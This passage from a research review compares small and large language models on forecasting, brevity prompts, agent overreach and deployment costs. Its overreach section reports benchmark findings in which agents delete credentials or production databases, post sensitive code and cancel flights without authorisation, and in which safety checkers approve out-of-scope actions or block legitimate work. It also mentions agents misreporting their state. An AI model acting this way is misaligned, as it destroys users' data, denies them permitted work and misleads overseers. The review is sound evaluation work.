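| Measles in US states, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Modern influenza in the US | +0.14, which could be chance |

The strategy game was Freeciv, in which computer players build empires. The software paused each game, generated a report on it, and prompted models to predict later values, such as a player's treasury or number of cities. More capable models did worse at long range on the four quantities that often fall, and better on the two that rarely or never do.

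The simulated epidemics isolate the cause more clearly. Each of 50 series grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers without labels and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models recognised the exponential growth and raised their high estimates to match, but barely changed their low estimates. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far too high. The more capable models did better on the straight-line series, which had a similar drop, so the drop caused them to score lower only when it followed accelerating growth.

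The reversal disappeared at short range and on influenza, where even the most explosive historical epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. For the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation tests, Merrill and colleagues chose episodes in which they knew that growth had ended. Any forecaster who expects a trend to continue will do badly on such episodes, so these tests can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles test is better evidence because it used all 1,339 usable state records from 1928 to 1962, regardless of severity. Its reversal is modest, though, and the 95% range for the correlation only just excludes zero.

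A model's score on the index reflects its age and training as well as its size. To separate these, the researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On 100 simulated epidemics, the larger model's median error at 210 days was about 3.6 times the smaller one's before instruction training and about 100 times after it. On straight-line growth, the four versions performed about equally. Size and instruction training each made the overshoot worse, and together they made it much worse.

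The study also found a threshold near 115 on the index, below which many answers contained no readable forecast. Mistral-7B, at 112, gave a readable forecast for 58 to 66% of the series, depending on the type of series. Answers without one usually described how the model would make the forecast but never gave the numbers. Some of the best long-range measles forecasts came from Mistral's larger models, at 128 and 129 on the index, well below the strongest models in the test. For this task, the best choice seems to have been a model somewhat above the threshold.

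### Large models told to be brief

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for cases where small models outperform large ones by running 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 questions from standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Large models (at least 70 billion parameters) did better than small ones (at most 10 billion) on 48% of the questions, and small models did better on 115 questions, or 7.7%.

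Hakim then tested seven models on those 115 questions with three prompts. The brief prompt limited mathematics solutions to 50 words, reading answers to 10 words, and explanations on multiple-choice questions to one sentence.

| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

Under the brief prompt, the large models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26 points. On mathematics they went from 13 points behind the small models to 8 points ahead, and on the harder science questions from 27 points behind to 16 ahead. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that their long answers caused mistakes.

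The large models' gains on the retest are probably smaller than they look. Hakim selected the 115 questions because small models had won on them, so part of the starting gap was due to chance in how the models responded to the original wording, and almost any change of prompt would have narrowed it. The large models overtook the small ones on only two sets, which contained 24 of the 115 questions. Hakim also chose the large models for the retest partly because they tended to over-elaborate, and calls the narrowing an upper-bound estimate.

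For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also told the model to give the letter of its answer, which the scoring program looked for. The normal prompt was just the question followed by the word "Answer", so a model that explained the right answer without naming its letter would have been marked wrong. That might be why the gap on easy school science questions was 71 points under the normal prompt and 19 under the brief one.

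The yes-or-no reading questions are a partial check, because their normal prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". The gap there did not narrow. Hakim's explanation is that a model needs to elaborate to connect facts across a passage, but the missing format instruction would explain the difference equally well.

However, Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. That sample came from all the questions, so misreadings could still be concentrated in the 115 where large models did badly. The mathematics result is harder to explain by format, because neither prompt said how to present the answer. But that result is based on 13 questions.

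The paper also gives three different figures for the average gap on the 115 questions: 28.4, 24.6 and 39.9 points. It counts 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Why a stronger model might do worse

Teo and Hakim both blame over-elaboration, since each unnecessary reasoning step adds a chance of error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length of reasoning shrank as capability rose. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that on simple mathematics, turning on reasoning mode helped models below about 4 to 8 billion parameters most. Larger models gained less because they could already solve most of the problems without it.

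The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls, and that models tend to write too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. A general instruction to be brief could therefore help on easy problems but hurt on hard ones.

It is hard to prove that length causes the errors, because models also write more on difficult problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 312 long answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model reconsidered its answer at least once in 71% of them, and accuracy was 12% lower in those cases. But most of the problems were difficult, and models reconsider more when they struggle. Hakim's method of changing the prompt and keeping the question the same is a better test, even though the brief prompt also changed the format.

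Teo's more specific explanation for the invoice results is that the premium model hedged, hesitating over borderline duplicates that a more constrained model simply flagged. The evidence for this is at most four failures. Five competing rules are also unclear unless someone has said which takes priority, so a model that hesitates when they conflict may be interpreting its instructions correctly. The company could add the order of priority to the prompt, or write the rules as ordinary code, which would apply them the same way every time.

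Confident extrapolation is the best-supported explanation, because both the straight-line series and the Llama comparison are evidence for it. It comes from recognising trends early, which is part of what makes strong models better at short range. Knowing that trends end did not always help. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might bring inflation down but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

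### What makes a reversal go away

Adding context to the prompt reduced or removed some of the forecasting reversals. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting and when the series began, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, one sentence saying that the numbers tracked a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. A company would normally give a model this kind of context, so the tests with unlabelled numbers probably overstate the problem for these two diseases.

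Naming the country and period made no difference on hyperinflation. In a separate check, four models correctly identified the crisis 46 times out of 48, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the result. Telling the models that the trend might not continue also didn't help on hyperinflation or COVID-19. The hyperinflation result is therefore the best candidate for a lasting reversal, though it covers only 12 episodes.

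The reasoning setting matters in some tasks and not in others. In the HAProxy test, gpt-oss-20b did worse at its highest reasoning setting because it ran out of time, and a lower setting solved the problem. Merrill and colleagues ran the measles forecasts with reasoning minimal or off for nearly all models. When they repeated part of the test with extended reasoning for three of the strongest models, the long-range correlation changed by less than 0.03.

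The choice of score can reverse the result. Most tests of language models as forecasters use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a model gave to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the earlier example, both models gave a 50% chance of more than 150 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.25, although their CRPS differs by a factor of 99. On the four game quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.51 by CRPS and +0.50 by a Brier score calculated from the same forecasts.

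Both scores are valid, but they suit different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to open an extra ward mainly needs the probability that cases will pass a certain number, which the stronger model predicted better. A hospital that orders supplies in proportion to the forecast would order too much because of that model's overshoot. Ordinary software could catch the most extreme errors by capping forecasts at the population size, which the models were not given but a health agency would know. No simulated epidemic had a population above one million, yet the larger Llama model's average error after instruction training was billions of times that number, even with the most extreme series left out.

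Some reversals in models that take images as well as text also persist when the prompt changes. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of open models and found the larger one ahead in 74.8% of comparisons. The exceptions were mostly in visual perception, reasoning about space across several images, and some science and mathematics topics. About a quarter of the 375 reversals remained when both models were prompted to reason step by step. In 251 of the 375, the smaller model became less accurate under the new prompt, which accounts for part of the narrowing of the gap between the models.

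A reversal can also disappear as models become more capable. Merrill and colleagues note that many of the cases from McKenzie's time turned out to be U-shaped, with scores recovering in still larger models. In their own experiments, scores had not recovered by Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested (155 on the index). GPT-5.5 Pro (161) came out too late for the study.

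## Measurements of agents doing more than they were asked

An agent can finish its task correctly and still do damage. Most benchmarks miss this because they check only whether the agent produced the result the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a simple case in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework for programmers, deleted all five files when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it still passed the benchmark's check for task completion because the junk was gone. Three of the four products tested on this folder destroyed the credentials.

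Qu and colleagues count an action as overreach if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place such as a password store. Deleting the credentials was overreach under this definition. An agent that only considers deleting a file has not overreached.

Overreach differs from incompetence, in which an agent fails at the job itself. The very small models in the HAProxy test that removed healthy servers had permission to remove servers but picked the wrong ones. Overreach also differs from an attack, in which an outsider plants instructions in, say, an email that the agent will read. Nobody tried to trick the agent in the folder example. Overreach and incompetence can be hard to tell apart, though, since an agent may delete a credentials file because it doesn't recognise what the file is.

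Qu and colleagues cite two cases in which an agent's overreach caused data loss. An agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one in the code editor Cursor erased the production database and backup of a company called PocketOS in 2026.

### Five hundred harmless requests

Qu and colleagues' benchmark, released in May 2026, contains 500 scenarios, each with an ordinary request that an agent can complete without overreaching. The team wrote 101 starting scenarios based on known security risks and past incidents, and software then varied the wording, the files and how clearly the prompt set limits. Each scenario contains traps, which are unauthorised actions that software can detect, such as deleting a credentials file. Over about 7,500 runs, software logged the agents' commands and file changes and applied fixed rules to determine whether an agent had set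 off a trap.

The runs covered four products and six models, but only three of the models ran in all four products. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI carry on by default, while OpenHands, an open-source framework, stops to ask the user whether to continue.

| Framework | Overreach with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overreach with MiniMax-M2.7 | Overreach with GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
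|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6's overreach rate varied by 26.6 points across frameworks, from 1.1% to 27.7%, while changing the model within one framework moved the rate by at most 15.9 points. Of the three models, Sonnet 4.6 overreached most in Claude Code and least in Codex CLI, so which model looks safest also depends on the framework. Agents in OpenHands had low overreach rates and completed no fewer tasks. The tests ran without the permission classifiers that some products offer, so the rates are for agents working largely unsupervised.

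These rates count every overreach equally, regardless of the harm. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overreached more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but it set off only 14 of the most serious traps, while GLM-4.6 set off 39. A company that worries mainly about lost data might prefer Sonnet 4.6 despite its higher rate.

The rules that detect traps also raise some false alarms. Two people checked 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged. They confirmed 19 of the flagged runs and found no overreach that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario, which makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios, so they can add at most 3 percentage points to any rate in the table. That is not trivial for Codex CLI, but it is too small to explain the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands.

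### How much comes from the framework and how much from the model

A later benchmark points the other way. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and look for help on a forum, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers ran four models in three frameworks, at low and high reasoning effort, and found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

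In this test, the average rate ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models but only from 18.1% to 19.7% across frameworks, so the range across models was about five times as wide.

The two studies may disagree because they compared different features of frameworks. The frameworks in the earlier benchmark differed in whether they stopped to ask, while every agent in the later one could message a simulated user. OpenHands' overreach rate never exceeded 4.5% in the earlier study, but it was 14.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the later one. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company can't rely on a framework's name and has to check when the framework stops to ask.

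Asking the user seems to reduce overreach. Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the others. The agents chose when to ask, so some of this gap may reflect easier tasks or more careful models. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower when the agent had asked. The share of runs in which agents asked ranged from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. The simulated user always answered and always refused actions it had not authorised, whereas a real user who gets forty such questions a day may start to approve them without reading.

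On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents did more than they were asked in 23.5% of runs when the pressure came from the normal circumstances of the job, and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Security tests built around attacks would therefore miss much of the problem. The difference could reflect training, since developers have worked hard on resistance to planted instructions.

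### Limits that nobody wrote down

While building their benchmark, Qu and colleagues ran 76 hand-picked scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overreached with the paragraph, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. Qu and colleagues concluded that a test with the limits in the prompt mainly measures whether an agent can match its actions to a list, rather than whether it can infer what a user would want.

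The size of the effect is still uncertain. A repeat of the MiniMax test without the paragraph gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where clarity varied along with four other features, the gap between the clearest and vaguest prompts was 2.6 points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7. Gaps this small could be due to chance.

A November 2026 experiment gave a much clearer result. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Many requests were incomplete. For example, one asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers without saying whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

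With the original requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 of the 128 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. The researchers then added a short statement to each request naming the permitted environment, owner and component. For example, a statement could limit changes to files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and were part of the login component. In 384 reruns, no agent proposed an action outside the scope. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which had unrelated problems finishing its work.

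The researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, so they were complete. A manager writing one has to think of every limit in advance, and partial statements may be much less effective. Yang, Zhou and colleagues cite a study that clarified only which environment a request meant. Agents still changed the wrong things in 40 to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything. A request that names its target may need no statement. On such requests, Claude Code and Codex proposed nothing out of scope, and Qwen Code proposed something out of scope 3% of the time.

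Some of this may not have been overreach. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the agents could not have known them. But they could have asked, and most people would object to an agent deleting files of uncertain ownership without asking.

The same gap defeats a common safeguard, in which a separate model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The checkers in the three products approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions. Stronger models didn't fix this. When the researchers reran the recorded cases, Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and a stronger OpenAI model approved 82. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 1 of 24, compared with 10 for the usual checker, because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. It also blocked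 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks, compared with 23 for the usual checker. Once the requests stated the scope, the original checkers approved only 8 to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

### Whether stronger models overreach more

If more capable agents overreached more, a company might be safer with a weaker model, and task scores would not show this. The evidence for this idea comes mostly from tests of whether agents stop when they should.

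In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 17 models attempted 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but stopped or asked for clarification on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When evidence of the flaw appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had read it in a tool's output.

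Liu and colleagues found that, within each model, solving the sound version of a task had almost no relation to stopping on the flawed version, with an average correlation of −0.10. Later models were not consistently better or worse at stopping. The Claude and Gemini families improved at stopping by 13 and 22 points over successive generations, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's models became better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. On the pairs where a model could do the sound task, GPT-5 stopped correctly on 66.5% of the flawed versions and the newer GPT-5.5 on 59.8%.

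Agents' choice of tools gives evidence against the idea. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. For a question about a calendar, an agent could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that can also open the user's emails and files. The software sometimes made the narrow tools fail with a temporary fault, such as a lost connection. The study counted an agent as overstepping if it used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

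The two smallest models overstepped most often, Qwen3-8B in 64.9% of tasks and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each stayed below 10%. Small models can also act when they should do nothing, as they did in the home-automation test when a request named a device that didn't exist.

The agents had permission to use all six tools, so the study measures poor judgement about risk rather than overreach in the strict sense. Some of the choices counted as overstepping are also defensible. Of the 53 times GPT-5.2 overstepped, it picked a broad tool first in only 5, and in 35 it had already tried two narrow tools.

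Another benchmark, *AURA-Eval* (2026), tested 20 models. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions, at 16.9%. Rates ranged from 36.5% to 52.0% for open models and from 24.5% to 47.5% for models with extra safety training. The strongest models acted unsafely in 26.8 to 40.0% of cases where there was no safe way to complete the request, compared with 5.4 to 7.4% where there was one.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cases where an agent can't complete its task without breaking its instructions. Its 30 tasks are security tests of websites, where going outside the agreed scope can be a crime. In one, an agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary employee and tries to find out whether that employee can read a restricted ticket. The instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket, but the only way to read this one is through a hidden page that reassigns it.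 The right response is to try the permitted route and report that it doesn't work.

Each of the eight models also attempted the tasks without limits, to measure how capable it was. A run with limits counted as a violation if the agent submitted the secret code, which it could get only by breaking the rules, or if a second model found a forbidden action in the log.

| Model | Tasks solved with no limits | Runs that stayed within the limits |
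|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% |

Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on solving the tasks and 35.6 points higher on staying within the limits. An expert who rechecked 100 runs agreed with 36 of the 50 violations flagged by the model that checked the runs, and found none that it had missed, so the true violation rates are probably somewhat lower. Correcting for this slightly widens Opus 4.8's lead.

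Among the other seven models, the more capable ones tended to break the rules more. The rank correlation across all eight is about −0.6, but this is weak evidence that strong models overreach, because it depends on Trinity and Nemotron, which may have stayed within the limits only because they rarely got far enough to break them. Without those two, the correlation is close to zero. Eight models and 30 tasks are also too few to settle the question, and Caldwell and colleagues present the work as a pilot.

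*ScopeBench* also limits what the stated-scope experiment can prove. Every prompt with limits stated them plainly, but the models still broke them in 13 to 66% of runs. Rewriting the limits as a formal set of rules made no consistent difference. Unlike in the stated-scope experiment, agents in *ScopeBench* could not finish their work without breaking a rule. Stating the scope clearly seems to prevent most overreach that happens because agents don't know the limits, but it is much less reliable when obeying means failing the task.

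How restrained Sonnet 4.6 appears depends heavily on the test. It was the most restrained of the 11 models in the tool study and of the 20 in *AURA-Eval*, but the least restrained of the eight in *ScopeBench*, and in Claude Code it had the highest rate of overreach of any combination that Qu and colleagues ran. A single score for staying in scope would hide these differences. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to affect overreach much, though it may cause over-elaborate answers. Zhang and colleagues found overreach in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

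### What this means for specialists

None of these studies compares a small model tuned for a business task with a large general model on overreach. Nearly all the models tested are general, and most are large. So the claim that a specialist is safer because it is trained for only one job is untested.

Yang, Bu and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models to prefer narrow tools, first on worked examples written by a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, then in a simulation that rewarded finishing a task with narrow tools. The rate at which Qwen3-8B overstepped fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics dropped by at most two points.

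In the breakdown by type of risk, the untuned 397-billion-parameter model was at about 33%, so a tuned small model was more restrained than its much larger teacher. Sonnet 4.6 was at about 3% without such tuning. The training tasks followed the same design as the test, which favours the tuned models, and nobody has shown that their restraint carries over to tools unlike those in the simulation.

A simpler method is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this on the same 544 tasks with eight models, three of which ran on local machines. Adding the information to the tool descriptions cut needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 points, while irrelevant details in the same format did not help. On most models, however, the information about power mainly delayed the switch to a powerful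 tool until the agent had tried the narrow ones.

Tuning for one behaviour can make another worse. Yang, Bu and colleagues also tested an existing safety-training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but raised the rate of using needlessly powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. On Ministral-8B, the same training lowered that rate slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, so the side effect depends on the model. A company that tunes a model on invoices also changes its weights, and a test of invoice accuracy would not reveal a shift like this. None of these studies measured overreach before and after tuning on a narrow task like this.

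The training data may be a bigger risk. The cleaned folder would count as a success in the logs that Belcak and colleagues would use to train specialists. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 19.1% of the runs that completed the task contained an unauthorised action. Those tasks were designed to provoke such actions, so an ordinary company's logs should contain far fewer. Even so, a specialist trained on every successful run would learn any overreach those runs contained. To prevent this, someone has to check the actions in the logs as well as the results, and add examples in which the right response is to stop or ask.

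A narrow job reduces the opportunity for overreach. A specialist that reads an invoice and returns five fields has no tool for deleting anything. The protection comes from the missing tools, so a large general model with the same restrictions would have it too. In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents exceeded their scope only when the software listed an option outside it, and they were more likely to do so when they had a competitive goal. Some newer models declined the option, but not reliably, and for reasons unrelated to scope. Blocking the forbidden actions in software prevented the harm from those actions, but an agent could still misreport its own state without leaving its scope.

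## Cost studies: price per call, break-even volume and mixed systems

Most published comparisons of small and large models cover only the price per call and omit costs such as permission checks and cleaning up training logs. A company that relies on that price alone could build a specialist model that never saves enough to cover its cost.

### What a deployment pays for

A provider's token price covers its hardware and staff. A company that runs its own small model pays for both directly, even when the hardware is idle. Some costs, such as testing, come with either choice.

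| Cost | Large general model from a provider | Small specialist on the company's own or rented hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | A price per input and output token | Hardware and electricity |
| Idle capacity | Part of the token price | The company pays for every unused hour |
| Labelled data | A few worked examples | Often thousands of examples |
| Tuning | None | Computing time for every training run, including failed ones |
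| Evaluation | A test set, and a retest when the provider replaces the model | A test set, and a retest after every training run |
| Staff | People to write prompts and connect the model to other software | The same, plus people to run servers and train models |
| Retuning | None, though prompts may need changes | New examples and another training run when the task changes |
| Errors | Rework, refunds and damage | The same, at a different error rate |

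Computing time for tuning is usually one of the smaller costs. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, Platt and Nayak (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about ship movements. The run took 12 hours on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. At $6.98 an hour, the cloud price that Patil (2026) uses in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, it would cost about $84. The budget also has to cover failed attempts. Platt and Nayak had already tried two other models, but one memorised patterns without understanding them and the other made up ship positions. They advise retraining every year because routes and regulations change.

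Labels can cost far more than computing. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart tuned a RoBERTa classifier on 21,000 labelled survey answers to sort others into 16 topics. They estimated that human labelling cost about $11,000. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, prompted with instructions alone, sorted 10,000 answers for $16. At that price, Walmart would have to sort nearly 7 million answers to recover the cost of labelling, even if the classifier ran for free. The classifier trained on those labels did perform better, with an F1 of 96% compared with 79% for GPT-3.5, or 83% with its best prompts. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably come closer.

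### What "10 to 30 times cheaper" measures

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* says that serving a model of 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much response time, energy and arithmetic as serving one of 7 billion. It cites a survey and three online articles for this range, which does not compare the prices customers pay. Size alone would account for much of the range, because the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters and an ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token.

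Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and cost. Patil ran two open models at full load on the same type of chip, with each parameter stored in 8 bits. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, cost $0.21 per million output tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a quarter as many parameters in total, cost $0.24. At 16 bits, Llama was cheaper, at $0.31 compared with $0.36 for Qwen3. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that parameter counts are an unreliable basis for estimating a company's costs.

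Many providers offer discounts that a comparison of list prices misses. According to Patil, batching work that can wait cuts the price by about half, and reusing the processed form of a long, repeated prompt can cut the price of that input to about a tenth. Customers can also save by putting several requests in one prompt. Mathur and colleagues put 20 survey answers into each GPT-3.5 prompt and reduced the cost of sorting 10,000 answers from $16 to $4.80. But when they put 50 answers in each prompt, 41.5% of the batches failed.

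### The cost of idle hardware

Belcak and colleagues, who made the 10-to-30-times claim, also describe the main objection to it. A provider's general model receives requests of every kind from many customers, which keeps its hardware busy, while a specialist receives only one company's requests for one job and may leave its hardware idle. Cost estimates also tend to omit the work of setting up servers and the difficulty of hiring people to run them. Belcak and colleagues reply that newer software can divide work among machines more flexibly and that set-up costs are falling, but they concede that "the jury is still out".

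Patil has since measured the effect of idle hardware. When a company rents a chip by the hour, its cost per million output tokens is

cost = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × output tokens per second)

The hourly price doesn't fall when there are fewer requests, so each token costs more. Patil tested Llama 3.1 8B at 1 to 200 requests a second, each with 512 input and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the full-load cost |
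|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2 |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0 |

At one request a second, the company pays 24 times the full-load cost per call, which cancels most or all of a 10-to-30-fold cost advantage over a large model on busy hardware. One request a second adds up to 86,400 a day, and a company that resolves 10,000 invoices a day with a dozen calls each would send only about 1.4 a second.

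A service that has to respond quickly cannot achieve the full-load cost. At 100 requests a second, half the requests waited more than 2.5 seconds for the first token. Patil found that 25 requests a second was the heaviest load at which 99% of requests got their first token within 0.3 seconds and the rest of the answer followed promptly. At that load, each token cost 18% more than at full load.

These figures assume that someone else uses the second chip in the rented machine. A company that rents the whole machine pays twice as much, about $15.20 per million output tokens at one request a second. In June 2026 Google charged $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus a smaller charge for input. An 8-billion-parameter model that gets few requests can therefore cost about as much per token as a far more capable one. Patil used random text and turned off the reuse of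 repeated prompts, so a real workload might cost less. At one request a second the savings would be small, because most of the bill is for idle time.

Cheaper hardware shortens the payback period, but the period still depends heavily on volume. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that a $2,000 consumer graphics card running a 24-billion-parameter model would pay for itself in 0.4 to 3 months, depending on which provider's model it replaced. This estimate assumes that the card runs at full speed for about 176 hours a month. If the company used a tenth of that capacity, payback would take roughly 4 to 30 months. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a break-even time of 8,772 days, or 24 years, for one consumer card processing a million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, it would be about 290 days.

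Companies can avoid most of the cost of idle hardware by renting a small model from a provider that charges by the token, or by running several specialist models on one machine as adapters to the same base model. Work that can wait is also cheap to run, since the company can save it up and rent a chip for a few hours.

### The break-even volume

A specialist usually costs money before it answers anything. If F is that fixed cost, and a call costs c_L on the large model and c_S on the small one, the number of calls needed to recover F is

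N = F / (c_L − c_S)

Two published cases show how widely N can vary, even with the same illustrative outlay of $5,000 for data, tuning and testing.

| | Diagnosis agent | Maritime model |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's cost per case or query | $0.0128 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $0.60 (GPT-4o) |
| Small model's cost | $0.0072 | $0.0023 |
| Saving | $0.0056 | about $0.60 |
| Volume needed to recover $5,000 | about 890,000 cases | about 8,400 queries |
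| Volume in the paper | 10,000 cases a year | 10,000 queries a day |
| Time to break even | 89 years | less than a day |

*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the company John Snow Labs, built around a 7-billion-parameter medical model. In five steps, the agent extracts the facts of a case, looks up medical literature, lists candidate diagnoses, compares the evidence for each and picks one. At 10,000 cases a year, it costs $72 and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $128, a saving of $56. A caption in the paper gives the annual saving as $280 to $560, but at the paper's prices, saving $560 would take 100,000 cases a year.

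Even the $56 depends on never paying for idle hardware. According to the paper, the model uses 24,000 tokens per case and processes 1.3 to 1.5 million tokens an hour on an A100, an older data-centre chip. So $0.0072 a case implies a chip price of about 40 cents an hour. The year's 10,000 cases would take less than 200 hours. If a hospital kept a chip running all year at that price for this job alone, each case would cost about 35 cents, or 27 times as much as Gemini. To avoid paying for idle time, the hospital would have to run cases in batches, which suits a review of old records better than a doctor waiting for an answer.

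Accuracy is a much better reason to use this agent. It got 60.1% of 915 hard cases right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 50.4%. If that gap held, the agent would make about 970 more correct diagnoses in 10,000 cases, and it would recover $5,000 in a year if each extra correct diagnosis were worth just over $5. But the large models answered in one step, without the agent's process or literature search. The small model got only 24.0% right without that process and search, so most of the agent's score came from them. Bayeshi and colleagues did not try the process with a large model.

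Platt and Nayak's maritime model saves money under almost any assumptions because each question comes with about 74,000 tokens of text giving the positions of 200 to 500 ships. They estimate that answering these questions would cost $2.19 million a year with GPT-4o and $8,400 with their own model.

The $0.60 per query and the $8,400 a year are both probably off. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and $0.60 a query is about $8 per million tokens. Patil says that input tokens typically cost about a fifth as much as output tokens, which would put Gemini 3.1 Pro's input at about $2.40 per million and a maritime query at about $0.19. The $8,400 implies renting an H100 for less than a dollar an hour, and at Patil's price a year would cost about $61,000. With both corrections, the model breaks even after about 29,000 queries, which still takes only three days.

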